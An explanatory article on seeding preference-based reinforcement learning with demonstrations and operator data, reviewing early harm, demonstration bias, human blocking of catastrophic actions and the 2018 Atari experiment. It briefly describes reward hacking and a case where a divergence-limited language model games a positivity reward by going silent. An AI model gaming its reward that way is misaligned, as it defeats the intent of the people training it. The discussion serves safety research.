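# Seeding reward models with demonstrations and operator data before online preference learning

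## Why an agent that learns from preferences is most dangerous at the start

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares pairs of short recordings of a machine's behaviour and says which is better. A program fits a scoring function to the answers, and the machine learns by trial and error to earn high scores. This approach suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach to deep neural networks, using video games and simulated robots. Companies that build chatbots now use a version of the method.

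Before people have stated any preferences, the reward model can't tell good behavior from bad, but the agent must still act to produce behavior for them to compare. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a factory floor it could break things or injure people. One remedy is to give the agent recordings of people doing the task before letting it explore, though the recordings also contain those people's habits and mistakes.

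### The parts of the system

The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action using a rule called its *policy*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Preference-based methods are designed for tasks where nobody can supply that number. They replace it with the output of a *reward model*, a learned function, usually a neural network, that scores situations or behaviour.

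People can teach the agent in two ways. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person, or an expert program standing in for one, doing the task. A *preference comparison* is a person's judgement of which of two short clips of behaviour is better. People who lack the skill to demonstrate a task can still compare clips if they can judge the result.

Suppose the agent drives a cart in a warehouse, carrying boxes from the loading bay to the packing desk. The short route runs right beside a shelf of glassware, down an aisle wide enough for a careful driver. The long route goes around the far end of the hall and passes the shelf at a distance. Until now a human operator has driven the cart, always slowly and by the long route. The warehouse's managers want prompt deliveries and no broken glass, but they don't care which route the cart takes.

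In Christiano and colleagues' method, three processes run side by side. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward. Software picks pairs of clips from recordings of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. Supervised learning then refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. This is *online preference learning*, in which people keep comparing clips of the agent's own behaviour while it trains. Updating the reward model during training matters because a fixed one invites *reward hacking*, in which the agent raises the predicted reward through behaviour that people do not want.

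### From choices to scores

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of a clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

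Suppose the cart passes the shelf with a metre to spare in one clip and scrapes past it in the other, and the clips' reward totals are 2 and 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

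To train the reward model, an algorithm adjusts its weights so as to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the set $D$ of comparisons collected so far:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i \in D} \Big[\, y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - p_i) \,\Big]$$

$p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first clip of pair $i$ wins, and $y_i$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and a half for a tie. If the person picks the clip with a metre to spare, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If they pick the scrape, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the gap between the two scores is nearly three times as strong. Surprising answers therefore move the scores most. People sometimes make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume each answer has a 10% chance of being random, which lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71.

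### Why the first hours are the worst

A new reward model is a network with random weights, so its scores for the two shelf clips differ only by chance and have nothing to do with glass. Muslimani and Taylor (2024) point out in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that, without earlier data, feedback from a teacher is the only way to improve such estimates. Meanwhile, the learning algorithm uses the scores just as it would use real rewards. If the network happens to score the view beside the shelf highly, the policy drifts towards the shelf.

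The teacher cannot help until the cart has driven, because the teacher judges clips of its driving. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) notes that people find a random policy's clips hard to judge, because the policy covers few situations and does nothing coherent. It therefore adds a warm-up phase, before any person gets involved, that rewards the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has already met. This makes the clips more varied, but it is dangerous for a cart beside a shelf of glassware, because hitting the shelf is also a new situation.

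Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) use the same kind of warm-up in simulation in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. They acknowledge that early interactions may be dangerous on a physical machine, and that the warm-up allows undesirable behaviour before any feedback exists. Without it, they would have to draw their first questions from a nearly empty store of recordings. *UBP2* (2026) describes a method that deliberately learns its reward without earlier recordings, as a more realistic test of how much a little feedback can achieve, but acknowledges that online interaction can be impractical in high-risk environments.

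Corrections then arrive slowly. An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information. Contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, so an hour of uninterrupted work gives 720 to 1,200 answers and at most as many bits. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the yield at only a few hundred bits per hour per person. Part of the shortfall arises because answers are least informative early on, when the agent needs them most. If both clips show the cart twitching in the loading bay, the person has no real preference, the answer is close to a coin toss, and the reward model learns nothing about glass from it.

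Richer questions help somewhat. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues found that people took about 4.4 seconds to give a word a yes-or-no label, which carries at most one bit, and 6.5 seconds to pick one word out of four and label it, which carries up to three. The richer question roughly doubles the maximum information a person can provide per hour, but that maximum is still low. A demonstration, by contrast, contains a human decision at every step. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) describes comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations.

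*Early harm* means harmful actions in the real environment while the reward model is still unreliable. A policy that starts from scratch can damage hardware or users' trust long before it has gathered enough experience to learn, as Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) warn in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It can do this simply because it doesn't yet know which actions are harmful. The claim that an agent is most dangerous at the start is an inference from how the method works, not a measured ranking of risks. A trained agent is more capable, and one that has learned to hack its reward could do worse damage than an untrained one.

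### Five things a seed can fix

*Seeding* means using demonstrations or operator data to set the agent's starting point before it learns from preferences. *Operator data* are records of people running or supervising a machine, including safe runs, moments when they took over the controls, and actions they blocked. Such data can go in five places.

The most direct approach is to train the policy itself on the operator data. In *behavioural cloning*, the policy learns by supervised learning to copy the operator's action in each recorded situation. Ibarz and colleagues began their 2018 Atari experiment this way. The cart would avoid the shelf from its first trip because the operator did, but it would also copy the operator's slow, long route.

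Earlier data can also shape the reward model's weights. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, and comparisons can then refine it. Muslimani and Taylor instead pretrain the reward network on low-quality recordings, assigning every step the lowest possible reward. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) keeps the initial reward function fixed and trains a second network on comparisons to correct it. Any of these methods could steer the cart away from the glass before anyone has compared a clip. The operator's habit would also affect the initial scores. If the good runs never use the short aisle, or only the bad recordings show it, that aisle starts with a low score.

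Demonstrations can also supply labelled comparisons. An *automatic label* pairs a demonstration clip with an agent clip and records the demonstration as the winner, without asking anyone. In the scheme of Ibarz and colleagues, an initial batch of *k* human-labelled pairs yields 2*k* automatically labelled ones. These give the reward model many early examples in which steady driving is preferred to erratic movement, so the policy is less likely to drive towards the shelf because of a random score. But the labels also favour a slow clip from the operator over a faster one from the agent, no matter how well the agent drove.

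A stricter approach uses the data to limit which policies the agent may try. Macuglia and colleagues clone the expert, draw a boundary around the clone, and let the agent explore only policies whose behaviour falls inside it. A full-speed dash past the glassware would fall outside. The boundary's radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for *n* demonstrations, so four times the data halves it. Their theory assumes that the expert is optimal, so a tighter boundary only helps. But with the warehouse operator as the expert, each further recording of the long route would leave the short aisle further outside the boundary.

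Finally, recordings can train a simulator. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues fit a model of how the environment responds to actions, use it to generate imagined behaviour, and have a user judge that behaviour before they deploy the agent. Any glass broken while the reward model is learning is therefore broken only in simulation. They collected the simulator's data with random policies, which a warehouse would want to avoid, but they note that safe expert demonstrations could be used instead. A simulator trained only on the operator's runs would have no data on the short aisle, so its predictions there would be unreliable.

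### Three kinds of demonstration bias

*Demonstration bias* is a systematic difference between what demonstrators did and what people want, including in situations the demonstrators never showed. Its three kinds need different fixes.

One problem with demonstrations is poor skill. For example, an operator oversteers and clips a pallet by accident. A more skilled driver would fix this, if one is available. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that high-quality demonstrations are rarely guaranteed in complex real settings, yet many methods still assume an optimal expert.

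Habits that are not requirements are harder to spot because they don't look like errors. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who always walks to the grocery through a park, although another route takes the same time. This behaviour is optimal but still systematically biased. The operator's slow driving may be a requirement near the glass, but in the empty hall it is only a habit, and a better driver might well share it. Pooling demonstrations from several drivers adds another hazard, because a policy trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average of the demonstrated actions (*Physical AI*, 2026). If one operator steers left of a pillar and another steers right, the average of the two steers into the pillar.

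The remaining kind is a situation that nobody demonstrated. For example, a pallet blocks the long route, and no recording covers the short one. A cloned policy can also reach such a situation through its own errors. A small error puts the cart slightly nearer the shelf than the operator ever drove. No example covers that position, so the next action is worse and the error grows. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the standard name for this, covariate shift.

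The recordings alone may not reveal which kind is present. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model the probability of a demonstrated path $\tau$ as

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures some feature of the path, such as distance from the shelf, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to it while demonstrating. The data depend only on the product. If it is near zero, the operator may not mind about the shelf, or may have been thinking about something else. Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by checking which ones vary widely between demonstrations, and then ask about those. The check makes sense for inattention. It would probably miss a habit, because an operator who always takes the long route shows no variation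 at all, and the route would look like something the operator cares about.

Comparisons can correct some of this later. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same three researchers, argues that when a robot's initial beliefs about the reward come from imperfect teaching, its early questions go to correcting those beliefs before it can make progress on anything else. The correction also depends on what the agent does. If the seed keeps the cart on the long route, people never see a clip of the short aisle, so their answers can't correct its score. The restriction that protects the glass can therefore also preserve the cart's habit of taking the long route. Cao and colleagues describe a version of this, in which incomplete demonstrations tie the policy to the demonstrated paths and limit its exploration.

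### Two questions for every scheme

The remaining questions about any seeding scheme are how much early harm fell, where anyone measured it, and where the demonstrators' habits and mistakes persisted in what the agent learned.

The first question is hard to answer. Much of the research takes place in simulators, often with a *synthetic oracle*, a program that replaces the person and answers comparisons using a known true reward. Researchers commonly report how well the agent performs and how many comparisons it needed. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions the agent took, though a scheme that needs fewer comparisons may leave less time for them.

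## Proposals of 2016 and 2017: stay near demonstrated behaviour, or have a person block mistakes

An early version of the idea appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). In its section on safe exploration, the paper notes that common exploration methods, such as occasionally choosing a random action, do nothing to stop a robot helicopter from flying into the ground. Engineers often prevent such failures by hard-coding a rule, for example one that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that it would work for a power grid.

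One of the six other approaches they list is to use demonstrations. If an expert has already shown near-optimal behaviour, the agent may not need to explore at all. If it does need to learn more, a small set of demonstrations could supply a baseline policy, and exploration away from that baseline "can be limited in magnitude". The proposal takes up one sentence, with no experiment and no definition of magnitude. Researchers have tried three kinds of limit, which for the warehouse cart would apply to how far each steering command departs from the operator's, how far the cart strays from places where the operator drove, or how much the probabilities of its actions change.

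The same list includes asking a person before any risky action. Amodei and colleagues warn that the agent may explore too much or too fast for anyone to check, has to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, and needs something safe to do while it waits.

### What a limit on exploration costs

García and Fernández (2014) built and tested a very similar method two years before this proposal, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. Their teacher was an automatic controller that did the task safely but not well. The agent stores pairs of situations and actions that imitate the controller. When a new situation lies within a set distance of a stored one, the agent takes the stored action plus a little random noise. When it lies further away, the controller takes over until the agent is back within that distance. The agent updates the store with episodes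 that score close to the best so far, so the region where it acts without the controller gradually moves.

In a simulated car-parking task with very little noise, the car never crashed in 500 attempts, but it parked only slightly better than the controller. With a hundred times as much noise, it achieved its best score but crashed 78.8 times on average, or about once in every six attempts. Increasing the noise another tenfold led to more crashes and a worse score.

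The controller parked by driving the long way round an obstacle, a habit much like the warehouse operator's. At the best-scoring noise level, the agent first shortened that route by passing closer to the obstacle, then found a shorter way round the other side and dropped the old route from its store. At the crash-free noise level, its performance stayed close to the controller's throughout. The noise level therefore controlled both the harm and how far the agent could move away from the controller's habit, and no value gave a good result on both.

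Training was also less safe at the start than later, even with a seed. When García and Fernández had the agent balance a pole on a cart with a high level of noise, they counted 126 failures in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 in the remaining 8,000. The failure rate was about twice as high early on, even though the agent began with a working copy of a safe controller. They think this is because parts of the copied behaviour were close to failure, and the agent moved away from them only later.

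### Starting from nothing

Christiano and colleagues used no demonstrations in 2017. One reason they gave was that people can't easily demonstrate some tasks, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Their best-known example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

The drawback is that all the early clips come from an untrained policy. These clips supplied a quarter of all comparisons in the robot tasks and the first 500 in the Atari games. For Atari, the reward model also trained on those first answers, for 200 passes over the data, before the policy began to learn. This was meant to reduce the risk that the policy would learn something bad from an untrained reward model and never recover, but it doesn't protect the surroundings. In the warehouse, the cart would still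 move at random until it had supplied clips for 500 comparisons, which would take someone 25 to 42 minutes to judge.

In the shooting game BeamRider, for example, the contractors were instructed to treat getting shot as very bad. The agent received no signal when it lost a life, so it could learn that getting shot was bad only from people's judgements, and they could judge only what the clips showed. That is a good way to learn in a game. With 700 human answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robot tasks, and with 5,500 it did well on some Atari games and poorly on others. Christiano and colleagues did not count harmful actions, and they had little reason to in a simulator.

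"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model then captured only part of what people wanted. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The policy had reached situations the early comparisons didn't cover. Demonstrations collected before training can go out of date in the same way.

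### Starting from recordings

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) addresses the opposite concern, that ordinary deep reinforcement learning may perform terribly for millions of steps. That is unacceptable in a data centre or a vehicle, where there is usually no accurate simulator to train in. However, there are often records of the previous controller at work, and Hester and colleagues wanted an agent that could use them to perform well from its first action.

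Their agent learns a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Before the agent acts, the algorithm makes 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone. Standard Q-learning updates, which move each estimate towards the reward received plus the highest estimate at the next step, would not be enough. The operator never drove the cart at the shelf, so the recordings don't show what happens if the agent does, and the network's estimate for that action is arbitrary because it depends on random starting weights. If that estimate happens to be high, the updates spread it to earlier situations.

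A *large-margin loss* deals with this. For each recorded situation, in which the expert took action $a_E$, the algorithm also minimises

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\,\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where $\ell(a_E,a)$ is 0 for the expert's own action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the operator steers away from the shelf, and the network values steering away at 1.0 and driving straight on at 0.9. The loss is then (0.9 + 0.8) − 1.0 = 0.7. If the value of steering away stays at 1.0, the loss reaches zero only when the value of driving straight on has fallen to 0.2. In short, the expert's action has to beat every alternative by at least 0.8.

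The agent also keeps learning from the demonstrations throughout training. Its store of past experience, called a *replay buffer*, discards the agent's own oldest records when it is full but never discards the demonstrations, and the margin loss continues to apply to them. This helps the agent remember what the expert did, but the loss treats an action the expert avoided because it was dangerous the same way as one the expert just never tried. At the junction where the operator always chose the long route, the loss keeps pushing down the value of the short aisle. The rewards the agent earns for itself can outweigh this pressure, but they have to keep doing so for as long as training continues.

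Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve recorded playthroughs by a human player for each. In 41 of the games, it scored higher over the first million steps than the same kind of learner without demonstrations. The learner without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent trained with demonstrations beat the player's best demonstration in 14 games. A network trained only to copy the player scored worse than the player in every game.

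A high early score is only indirect evidence of less early harm. The method does not prevent dangerous actions, and one action in a hundred was random from the start. It also needs the game's own reward, which Ibarz and colleagues later replaced with a reward model learned from comparisons.

### A person who blocks mistakes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, counted catastrophic actions directly and aimed for an agent that never takes one, even during training. The person overseeing the agent decides which actions are catastrophic, meaning unacceptable at any stage of learning. For a car learning to drive, going slowly is tolerable but hitting a pedestrian is not.

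At each step, the overseer sees the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action looks catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The software records every proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it. Saunders and Sastry did this job for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. They then paused the game and trained a classifier on these records to predict which actions a person would block. They set its threshold to let no catastrophe through, even if that meant blocking some harmless actions. The classifier then replaced the human overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

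Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers had to choose an outcome in each of the three games to treat as one. A player can avoid each of these outcomes at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Agent without oversight | Agent with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
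| Space Invaders | Shooting its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | More than 10,000, at 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

The agents still learned to play well. The Pong classifier also worked, without retraining, on agents of other designs, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was only a partial success, because a fifty-fold reduction in deaths still left about a hundred per million frames. The classifier sometimes missed ways of dying that did not resemble its training examples.

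Blocking probably passes on fewer of a person's habits than demonstrations do, since the overseer never shows the agent how to play. But it can still rule out a useful strategy. Some Space Invaders players shoot a slit through their own barrier and fire from behind it, which the rule against hitting barriers forbids. Saunders and colleagues noticed this problem, but their agent did not appear to use that strategy anyway, and the rule did not hurt its performance.

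### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large penalty alone would stop an agent from causing catastrophes. An overseer first blocked all of the comparison agent's catastrophes, as before, but afterwards the agent was only penalised for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could hope to earn in a game, so no gain from a catastrophe could outweigh it. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but in all three games its catastrophe rate settled above zero.

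In Pong, they traced the cause by measuring how often the blocked agent still *attempted* a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. It made about 12 attempts per thousand games. When they removed the random part of the agent's behaviour, the rate rose to 79. When they kept the randomness but switched off learning, it fell to 3, and with both switched off it was zero. The cause was therefore the continued learning. An agent that has stopped making a mistake no longer gets examples of it, and further updates to the network gradually erase what it had learned, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. In one agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

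This is directly relevant to seeding because the comparison agent also began with hours of human-supervised play, and it still caused catastrophes after the block was removed.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues also worked out why their method would not scale. The time a person must spend is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person must sit through for each such example. For Pong the figures were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations per example, which comes to a little over four hours.

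Four hours was enough only because the agent was new and constantly tried to enter the forbidden zone, which provided plenty of examples. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If $\rho$ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Where catastrophes are hard to reach, even a new agent needs a long period of supervision. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it could fall off, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

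The two remedies of this period conflict. An agent trained on good demonstrations should rarely attempt anything catastrophic, so an overseer must wait longer for the examples of catastrophic actions needed to train a classifier. Saunders and colleagues suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early on, possibly in simulation. They also suggest calling in the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region, but that requires a program that never fails to call. Researchers working on robots and vehicles later collected records of human interventions from ordinary supervised operation.

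### Why a safe start may not be enough

Saunders and colleagues considered starting from demonstrations and judged it useful but insufficient. They expected a policy copied from a person to be much safer than a random one, especially if the person knows an easy way to do the task that stays well clear of danger. But they argued that any difference between the person and the copy can lead to an unsafe action, and that later reinforcement learning can bring catastrophic behaviour back. They did not test an agent that started from demonstrations, although the agent that received only penalties is good evidence for the second claim.

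If the demonstrator is safe, the argument fails only when both reasons are wrong in the case at hand. But the demonstrator may not be safe. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) deals with baselines that break the safety rules. Its method controls how far the learner stays from such a baseline as training proceeds.

Copying demonstrations works only if the copy's errors are harmless, and García and Fernández found a clear case where they were not. They recorded 100 simulated helicopter flights by a safe controller, stored all 600,000 pairs of situations and actions, and had the agent take the action from the most similar stored situation. It crashed continually because small errors led it into situations that no recording covered. A different procedure produced a good copy from fewer than 50,000 pairs. The copy flew the helicopter, and the controller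 took over whenever the situation was unfamiliar, which added the missing examples. Copying can therefore work, but in this case it worked because the controller remained available.

Conditions would also have to stay the same. In the parking task, García and Fernández made the car's controls three times as noisy after the copying finished. The copy, which had never crashed before, then kept hitting the wall even without exploration.

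Later learning would also have to stay within safe limits, and a limit measured from a copy of the operator may not ensure this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a common limit based on KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities for the same action. Suppose the warehouse operator would never drive into the shelf, but a copy that has never seen this exact situation gives it a chance of one in a thousand. A new policy that always drives into the shelf is then only ln 1000, or about 6.9, away from the copy, although its distance from the operator is infinite. A careful imitator *should* give some probability to actions it can't rule out, so a learner seeking reward could choose those actions and still stay close to the copy.

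Cohen and colleagues showed something similar with a language model trained to play a teacher. They rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive and limited its total divergence from the original model to 20 over a whole conversation. The agent used much of that limit early on by switching to saying nothing. The student's replies then became empty too, the scoring program rated them as neutral, and staying silent added almost no further divergence. As a remedy, they proposed an imitator that gives each action only the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks for help when those models differ too much. With high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real demonstrator. Nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when they wrote.

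A limit that acts on each action has worked better. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, begin with a cautious policy from a simulator or earlier data. At each step $t$ the agent may take its own action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^{t}\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

$c_{<t}$ is the harm so far in this episode, $d$ is the most harm allowed, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later harm less weight. $Q_c$ is a deliberately pessimistic forecast of the harm to come if the agent takes this action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is too high, the cautious policy takes over at once. The forecast becomes less pessimistic as the agent learns how its surroundings behave, so takeovers become rarer and the agent can leave the cautious policy's route. García and Fernández's agent had no such way to avoid the trade-off between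 crashing and keeping to habits.

Wendl and colleagues tried this on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout training and by the end earned about twice the reward of its cautious starting policy. They prove that the limit holds with high probability if the starting policy is safe, the surroundings respond smoothly to actions, and the agent estimates its uncertainty accurately. The limit applies to the average harm per episode, so it allows occasional accidents, whereas Saunders and colleagues wanted none.

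The proof also assumes a measure of harm separate from the reward. An agent that learns from comparisons usually has no such measure, and its reward model can't supply one at the start. Someone would have to specify in advance that broken glass counts as harm, and give the cart a way to detect it.

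## The 2018 Atari experiment: imitate first, then learn from comparisons

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined the two main methods of 2017. Their agent first learns to imitate a human player, then learns from a reward model trained on comparisons, without ever receiving the game's score. Christiano and colleagues had already learned a reward from comparisons, but their agent began with a random policy. The earlier method that began with demonstrations, by Hester and colleagues, still needed the game's score.

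The researchers added demonstrations because learning from comparisons alone has two weaknesses. A random policy produces few clips worth judging, and each answer carries little information. A player who knows the game can show the agent where to go in a few minutes. Although the researchers weren't trying to make early training safer, the experiment follows the same order as seeding, with demonstrations before comparisons, so it is relevant to early harm too.

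### The protocol

The agent acts 15 times a second, and a clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. With the largest labelling budget, training goes like this:

1. An expert game tester plays each game three to nine times. (These are the same recordings that Hester and colleagues used.)
2. The algorithm trains the policy to imitate the recordings, for 20,000 batches of data.
3. The resulting policy plays the game, and the software stores what happens.
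4. The software picks 500 random pairs of clips from this play. For each pair, an annotator picks the better clip or calls it a tie. If the annotator can't compare the two, the software discards the pair.
5. Optionally, the software also pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the recordings and marks the recording as the winner, which adds 1,000 automatic labels.
6. The reward model trains on all these labels for 50,000 batches.
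7. The policy trains on the recordings again, for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the reward model.
8. The agent plays for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then labels some new pairs, and the reward model trains on everything labelled so far. This step repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in total.

The software holds back just over a third of the labels for checking. Without automatic labels, that leaves about 316 pairs for training the reward model, which goes over each pair roughly 2,500 times, in batches of 16, before the main loop begins. To keep the model from memorising them, Ibarz and colleagues add noise to the images, randomly switch off parts of the network during training and penalise large rewards.

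The software stores the agent's experience without rewards, and the reward model scores each piece of experience each time the policy trains on it. A correction to the reward model therefore changes the rewards for all stored experience, including the demonstrations.

### Why the policy trains on the demonstrations twice

The first round of imitation is meant to produce clips worth comparing. It doesn't need a working reward model, because the margin loss that Hester and colleagues used requires only a record of which action the player took.

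The margin loss makes the network rate the player's action highest, but it doesn't make the network's estimates of future reward consistent from one step to the next. Hester and colleagues note that the network needs this consistency to keep improving once the agent starts to act. Training for it requires a reward for every step of the demonstrations, which the reward model can supply only after the first round.

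Suppose a recording shows the player picking up a key, and the trained reward model scores that step at 0.2 and the two steps before it at zero. The algorithm adds up rewards over up to three steps, multiplying each by 0.99 for every step of delay. For the action two steps before the pickup, it moves the action's estimated value towards 0.99² × 0.2, or about 0.196, plus the discounted value of what comes afterwards. In the first round, the untrained reward model would have given the pickup a small random score. Ibarz and colleagues leave this part of the training on anyway, because the noise helps prevent the network from fitting the recordings too closely.

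In the warehouse, the first round would train the cart to steer as the operator did. The second would assign a value to that steering, which the cart could later use to check whether a different manoeuvre was better.

### Games, budgets and conditions

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues left out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, the character collects keys to open doors while avoiding deadly traps. Finishing the first level requires visiting at least 15 of its 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

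They compared four ways of training:

- imitation alone
- comparisons alone, with no demonstrations
- demonstrations and comparisons
- demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels

Each method that used comparisons ran separately with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. The 6,800-label schedule uses 500 labels before the main loop and the other 6,300 at a falling rate during it. The published formula gives roughly 50 labels after the first round of play and five after the last, with half of the 6,300 used in the first 12 million steps. The smaller schedules reduce these label counts in proportion.

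In most runs, the annotator was a synthetic oracle that preferred whichever clip earned more points. In some runs, contractors with no reinforcement learning experience compared the clips instead. These runs all used demonstrations, no automatic labels, and one of the two larger budgets. Ibarz and colleagues repeated each oracle experiment three times.

### What the demonstrations added

The table gives average scores. The last two columns come from runs with 6,800 oracle labels. The imitation scores are from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings with somewhat different training settings.

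| Game | Human player | Imitation alone | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | No figure given | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | −20.4 | 19 | 19 |
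| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues give three different counts of how often their method beat imitation. In the results, they report that demonstrations plus comparisons won in eight of nine games, all but Private Eye, and that in six games this held in every condition, even with the fewest labels. In the abstract they give the number as seven, and in the discussion they tie it to a budget of about 1,000 comparisons. All three counts can be true if, in one game, the method beat imitation on the smallest budget but lost in another condition, perhaps with human labels. They don't explain the difference.

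Private Eye is the exception because imitation already does well there. Adding comparisons lowered the score substantially unless the automatic labels were included.

With comparisons alone, the agent made no real progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The main problem was exploration. If the agent never reaches the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, every clip is worth zero points, the oracle labels every pair a tie, and the reward model has nothing to learn. A poor reward model can't be the main cause, because the learner that Hester and colleagues trained without demonstrations used the game's real score and still averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye.

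Exploration methods have improved since 2018. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) presents an agent that rewards itself for learning progress and starts to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, although most methods of this kind still score nothing. This helps in a simulator, but seeding is meant to avoid that much dangerous exploration on a real machine.

Demonstrations also helped a lot in Hero and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, the agent with demonstrations did better on the smallest budget than the agent without them did on the largest. Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the other games, and they hurt performance in Enduro.

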